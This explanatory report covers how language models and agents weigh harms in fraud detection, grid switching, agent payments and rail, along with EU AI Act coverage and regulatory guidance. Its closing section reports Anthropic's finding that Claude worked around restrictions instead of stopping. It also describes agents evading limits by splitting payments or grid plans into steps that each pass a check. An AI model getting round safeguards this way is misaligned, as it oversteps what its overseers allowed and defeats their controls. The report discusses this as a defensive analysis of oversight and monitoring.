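Many of the choices people give language models have no right answer to check them against. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 such tasks to six models and 100 Americans. Three-quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, while most of the models rarely did. GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10% in a restaurant, whereas people tipped nearly 20%. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the tasks, and the models differed among themselves on 27. Nobody had configured the models to tip a certain amount or accept a certain premium. The main data is from 2024, so these particular differences may be gone.

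*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had three models choose between two options in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. All three tended to favour exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection with others. Neither study asked the models how likely each outcome was, so we cannot tell from the choices alone whether a model that recommends the city values growth more highly or expects the move to go well.

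### Payments, grids and railways

None of these studies measured a language model's cost ratio for payment fraud, grid protection or railway signalling. Most of the evidence is medical, and the cases are short written descriptions that each end in a single decision. The training study comes closest, since its 20 topics include credit card defaults and machine failures, but it supplied the costs rather than measuring the models' own.

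Most research on fraud has not focused on measuring the tradeoffs that language models make. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review, finds that most studies use language models to support existing fraud systems. When a model is more directly involved in the decision, the studies usually treat cost, the accuracy of the model's probabilities and the effect on escalations as secondary.

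The closest thing to a measurement concerns money laundering. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) reports that false positives made up 39% to 64% of all cases in one test, depending on the model, while false negatives made up at most 4.7%. The detailed results for one model, GPT-OSS-120B, suggest that it could hardly tell laundering from legitimate transactions and flagged nearly everything, rather than that it strongly preferred catching criminals. It flagged 1,062 of 1,251 laundering transactions (85%) and 2,168 of 2,502 legitimate ones (87%). A conventional statistical model caught fewer of the laundering transactions, 711, but wrongly flagged only 127 legitimate ones.

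A bank could run a better test with the records it already has. The revealed-preference method needs only prompts and replies, and the May study cost roughly $10,000 in fees. The bank could ask a model for the probability that each past payment was fraudulent, ask separately whether to block it, and compare the fitted cost ratio with its own. Checking the probabilities would be harder, because a bank rarely learns whether a payment it blocked was genuine.

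## Language model agents in payments, power grids and railways

A language model agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a simulator, a database or a payment account, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. On power grids and in payments, designers mostly add agents on top of the older automatic systems. The agent proposes a plan, ranks problems or explains an alert, and a solver, a relay or a bank's rules can still block the action, which catches some of the agent's mistakes. But the agent decides which options get checked, which problems a person sees first and when to ask for help, and each of those choices involves weighing one harm against another.

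### Opening power lines during a wildfire shutoff

Utilities in fire-prone areas shut off some transmission lines before dangerous winds, so the remaining lines have to carry more power. Disconnecting one more line can sometimes relieve an overload, because power divides among parallel paths and removing one changes the flow on the others. Finding the right lines to disconnect is hard because there are so many combinations. On a test grid with 186 lines, there are about a million ways to disconnect up to three.

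Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained a language model to suggest which lines to disconnect. They started with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had it imitate a conventional optimization program. For each scenario, the program looks for the plan with the lowest value of

Σ *c* × *P* + *γ* × Σ *S*.

Here *P* is the output of each generator in megawatts (MW), *c* is its cost per megawatt, *S* is the demand cut off at each point on the grid, and *γ* is the penalty for each megawatt cut off. Engineers call these cutoffs load shedding.

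Suppose one plan costs $50,000 in generation and sheds 10 MW, while another costs $62,000 and sheds 4 MW (invented figures). The more expensive plan is better only if *γ* is above $2,000 per megawatt. *γ* therefore determines how much a utility would pay to keep customers connected, but the paper doesn't give its value. The formula also applies the same penalty everywhere, so a megawatt lost at a hospital counts the same as one lost at a warehouse.

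The language model's prompt lists the lines that the shutoff has disconnected, the lines the model may disconnect and how many it may choose, but omits *γ*, demand and costs. The model learns the tradeoff only from examples of the program's plans. These examples and the test cases came from the same set of 200 scenarios. If a utility decided that load shedding should count twice as much, it would presumably have to solve the scenarios again and retrain the model.

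The optimization program uses a simplified "DC" calculation that ignores voltage, so Chehade and Zhu had the trained model propose several plans for each scenario and ran them through a full "AC" calculation. They then trained the model on 440 pairs of plans to prefer the one with the better voltages. Their penalty adds up how far each point on the grid is from its normal voltage. With the settings in the study, ten points 1% off count the same as one point 10% off. A 1% deviation is usually harmless, whereas some relays in Spain disconnected plants at about 10% above normal. A utility that used this penalty would probably want to give large deviations more weight.

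Before training, half of the model's plans led to a grid state for which the AC calculation found no solution. Training reduced that share to under 10%. A simple neural network trained on the same examples failed less often still. Its typical plan was also cheap, although its worst plans were more expensive. The case for using a language model therefore depends mainly on whether operators find it easier to work with.

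Ordinary software checks each plan before anyone can use it. It rejects plans that disconnect too many lines or include unavailable ones, then uses the DC calculation to check whether the rest are feasible. The AC check is optional. If no plan passes, the system does nothing. Chehade and Zhu call this a safe default, but it also involves a tradeoff, because it leaves the overload in place to avoid the harm a rejected plan might cause.

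The simulation doesn't include protective relays, which on a real grid could still disconnect a line based on their own settings, whatever the agent had planned. In Ohio in 2003, a line came within a relay's reach. A DC check can't show whether a plan would cause this because it assumes normal voltage, so an operator could follow an approved plan and still lose the line.

### Ranking and repairing grid problems

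Other prototypes use the language model to coordinate and leave the calculations to established software. In *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), an engineer types a question and the agent chooses which calculations to run. To find a grid's weak points, a solver calculates what would happen if each line failed, and the language model ranks the results.

In one example, losing a single line pushes two others to 118% and 121% of their ratings and lowers the voltage at one point to 92.8% of normal. The model ranks this failure as more critical because it causes both kinds of problem. That is reasonable, but the ranking uses no formula to weigh overload against low voltage. The engineer can trace every number to the solver but has only the model's explanation for the ranking. If the utility strengthens the lines at the top of the list first, the ranking determines which customers stay exposed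 to a failure for longer.

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, turn this division of labour into a rule that an agent may report a number only if it came from a trusted program and passed an explicit check. If the check fails, the agent can retry a limited number of times, and it must report that it failed if no retry passes. One of their agents tried to fix 39 cases in which a grid had exceeded its limits after losing equipment. It repaired 17 of them and reduced the total violations by 52.3%.

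The check can show that a repair keeps currents and voltages within limits, but not that the agent chose well among several acceptable repairs, such as running an expensive generator or cutting off a village. A designer could have the solver choose by cost, but someone would then have to put a price on cutting off the village, as with *γ*.

These are all research systems tested on simulated grids. Live use appears to be more modest. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator was about to pilot Genie, a program from the company OATI that uses generative AI to read reports of planned maintenance outages, which engineers had been doing by hand. It could still matter if the program failed to flag a report that an engineer needed to see.

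### Reviewing suspected fraud and money laundering

Language models can read evidence that a card payment score leaves out, such as the text of a message. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) had a model judge whether messages were scams. The model alone wrongly flagged 17.2% of genuine messages. This fell to 3.5% when the system looked up similar confirmed scams and company policies and added them to the prompt.

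This design lets staff add a new type of scam to the database without retraining the model, but doing so also changes the balance between the two errors. If staff add hundreds of scam messages that mention parcel deliveries, the model may start to flag genuine delivery notices, even though nobody has changed a threshold. A bank would need to remeasure both error rates after each large update.

Language models have done much worse at finding money laundering in transaction records. *AMLworld-Compact* tested seven, including the one that flagged nearly everything. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that were correct with the share of laundering caught, ranged from 40.7% to 50.6%. Flagging every transaction would have scored 50%, and conventional models scored 68.1%. About one in 800 transactions in the full set was laundering. The models' flags were hardly more accurate than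 random ones, so on the full set they would stop roughly 800 legitimate transactions for each illegal one.

The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. Their prompts didn't identify the transaction to judge, and some left it out altogether. The conventional models received ready-made measures of suspicious patterns, and the researchers chose those models' thresholds using the test answers. The transactions were synthetic. The results are a good reason not to deploy these models with these prompts, but they provide little evidence about what a better-designed system could do.

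The study's findings on explanations matter more for human review. In a sample of 1,000 answers, simple checks on the wording passed 84.5% of correct verdicts and 56.2% of wrong ones. An investigator who accepts an answer because it uses the right terms would often accept a mistake.

An agent can also change a bank's tradeoff without changing any of its rules. In an invented example, the bank's existing system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are real frauds. An agent closes 600 of the alerts as harmless, including 10 real frauds. The bank avoids 590 needless investigations but misses 10 frauds, so it is treating a missed fraud as at most 59 times as bad as a needless investigation. Anyone who audited only the bank's rules would miss the change.

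### Agents that buy for a customer

Payment companies have also started to let agents spend money. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a programme in which an agent pays with a token, a stand-in card number whose use the customer can restrict. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, lets customers approve a purchase in advance by signing a "mandate" with conditions such as a maximum price.

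The bank that issued the card can still refuse the payment, but its rules may treat an unfamiliar computer or several quick purchases as signs of theft, and a legitimate agent could trigger both rules. If the bank loosens these rules for agents, a criminal who takes over an agent may get through too. The bank can use the token to recognize that an agent is paying, but not to check whether the customer wanted what the agent is buying.

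That judgement now belongs partly to the agent, which must decide when to ask the customer. Let *a* be the cost of interrupting the customer, *w* the cost of a wrong purchase and *p* the chance that the purchase is wrong. If asking always prevents the mistake, the agent should ask when

*p* > *a* / *w*.

If an interruption costs the customer €1 and a wrong purchase costs €30 in money and trouble, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above about 3%. For a €2,000 flight that the airline won't refund, the threshold falls to 0.05%. These thresholds assume that asking always helps, which is optimistic, because people who receive many requests may begin to approve them without reading, including the most important ones.

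A price limit in a mandate is easier to enforce, since software can reject anything above it, but it controls only the price. An agent told to spend up to €200 on running shoes can buy the wrong size for €180 without breaking the limit. Who bears the loss will depend partly on whether the customer is considered to have authorized that payment.

### Railways

This section has no railway experiments comparable to those on power grids. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in power systems, vehicles, robots, drones, high-performance computing and communication networks, but not in rail. That omission doesn't prove that no railway uses them.

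An agent could plausibly help decide which of two late trains should go first through a junction. If it requested a conflicting route, the interlocking would block the request, just as it would block a signaller's. As long as the equipment worked, the agent's choice would therefore affect delay but not the protection against collision.

During degraded working, when equipment has failed, the interlocking offers less protection, so an agent advising staff could contribute directly to a collision. An agent could also affect safety through the data it supplies. If it entered too high a figure for a train's braking ability into the European Train Control System, the automatic brakes would still have final control but might act too late.

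### What the EU AI Act covers

The preamble to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A conventional relay or interlocking therefore falls outside the Act. Michigan's unemployment system would also have fallen outside it if it had operated in Europe, although EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people. The Act wouldn't cover a bank's rule to block cards above a certain fraud score, but it probably would cover the statistical model that produces the score.

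The Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including safety components used to run critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A system used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

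The effect on a grid agent is uncertain. The switching planner seems to be a performance tool because it is meant to reduce costs and load shedding, but a bad plan could endanger health by cutting off a hospital. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, before the amendment, include a test of whether a system directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. Under the guidelines, companies should also consider whether a backup could prevent the damage. In one example, a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems still work independently.

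By that reasoning, an agent may escape the strictest rules because it has relays behind it. This makes sense for burnt transformers, which relays are designed to prevent, but less sense for blackouts, because relays protect equipment by disconnecting it and can spread an outage, as they did in 2003. The European Commission also limits this category to companies that a member state has designated as critical. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

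Rail systems come under a different part of the Act, which covers products that already have their own EU safety laws. An AI safety component in a railway product can count as high-risk, but most of the Act's detailed requirements don't apply to it directly. Instead, the EU has to take those requirements into account when it writes new rail rules.

The Act regulates fraud detection less strictly. It lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The compliance company Modulos points out that the entry on life and health insurance has no such exemption. At least under the credit entry, a bank can therefore use a language model to block card payments without meeting the high-risk requirements on testing, records and human oversight. The exemption makes it easier to fight fraud, but customers whose payments are needlessly blocked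 have to rely on payment and data protection law.

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The July amendment postponed them, and these dates are now in force:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products with their own EU safety laws |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

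Other systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A utility could therefore install an agent in 2027 and keep it largely unchanged without having to meet the high-risk rules. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

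### Guidance for grids and railways

Regulators and security agencies have been more direct than the Act about who should make decisions. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several others published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for companies that run industrial control equipment. The agencies advise keeping people involved, designing systems to fail safely and not relying on language models for safety decisions.

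In North America, NERC's mandatory standards require certified people in the jobs that control the transmission grid in real time, so an agent can advise these operators but can't hold their jobs. In guidance on AI issued in May 2025, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, asked companies to match their precautions to the risk. The guidance creates no new legal duties.

European rail law is broader and applies regardless of the technology. A company that makes a significant change to the railway must identify the hazards, show that it has controlled them and have an independent body assess its work. Britain has kept the same method. An agent that helped signallers choose routes might well count as a significant change, but the company proposing it makes the initial judgement.

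### Written values and relay settings

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should weigh harms. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, lists considerations such as how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they have consented. It also sets a few absolute limits, including a ban on helping to attack power grids or financial systems. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, so OpenAI's own rules override those of a business using the model, which override the user's. A bank could therefore instruct a model, as a business, on the relative cost of missing a fraud and blocking a legitimate payment, though models vary in how well they follow such a ratio.

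A relay settings sheet is the nearest equivalent on the grid. It lists the values that an engineer has chosen for one relay.

| | Relay settings sheet | Developer's document |
|---|---|---|
| When to act | For example, below 98 ohms for one second | After weighing likelihood, severity, consent and other factors |
| How to check | Feed in a test current and time the trip | Give the model many cases and study its choices |
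| How to change it | Enter a new value | Revise the text, retrain the model and test it again |
| Reasons given | Usually few | Often several paragraphs |

Language model developers' documents, such as constitutions, explain values better than a relay's settings sheet does. Someone who reads on the sheet that a relay waits one second doesn't learn whose equipment or power supply the engineer had in mind. But that reader can predict from the sheet what the relay will do, while two careful readers of a constitution could expect different decisions in the same case.

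Anthropic's document comes close to giving a number in one place. It suggests imagining the same request sent by many different people, and says some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse them. Refusing at that level implies that helping the one malicious sender is at least 999,999 times as bad as refusing one honest sender. The document says Claude should help with other tasks even if most senders meant harm, because they could do little damage. It leaves Claude to judge where most tasks fall between these extremes.

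### When a restriction blocks an agent

The constitution also says that when Claude meets an obstacle, such as a denied permission, reporting that it can't complete the task is much better than getting around a safeguard. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

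"Most" refers to the cases Anthropic reported, not to every time Claude met a restriction, so we can't infer from it how often Claude stops when it should. The problem matters for grids and banks even if none of the cases involved them. A relay that can't open its breaker tries another way to cut the power only if an engineer has provided one, but an agent with general tools may find a workaround that its designers never considered.

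An agent could easily get around some of the older restrictions by splitting an action into steps that each pass the check. If a bank requires extra checks above €500, an agent can split a €600 purchase into two payments of €300. If a grid program accepts plans that disconnect up to three lines, an agent can submit two plans in a row. People use such tricks too, but an agent can try many variations quickly and may not recognize that the limit was meant to cover the total.

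Al-Refai and colleagues find weak monitoring of agents while they run, and inadequate human oversight, in all four fields they survey. Better monitoring could catch a split purchase by adding up payments over a day. It is more reliable to check the state of the system instead of the wording or size of each request. A railway interlocking does this. It would keep the signal red while it detected another train on the track, however many times an agent requested a route.
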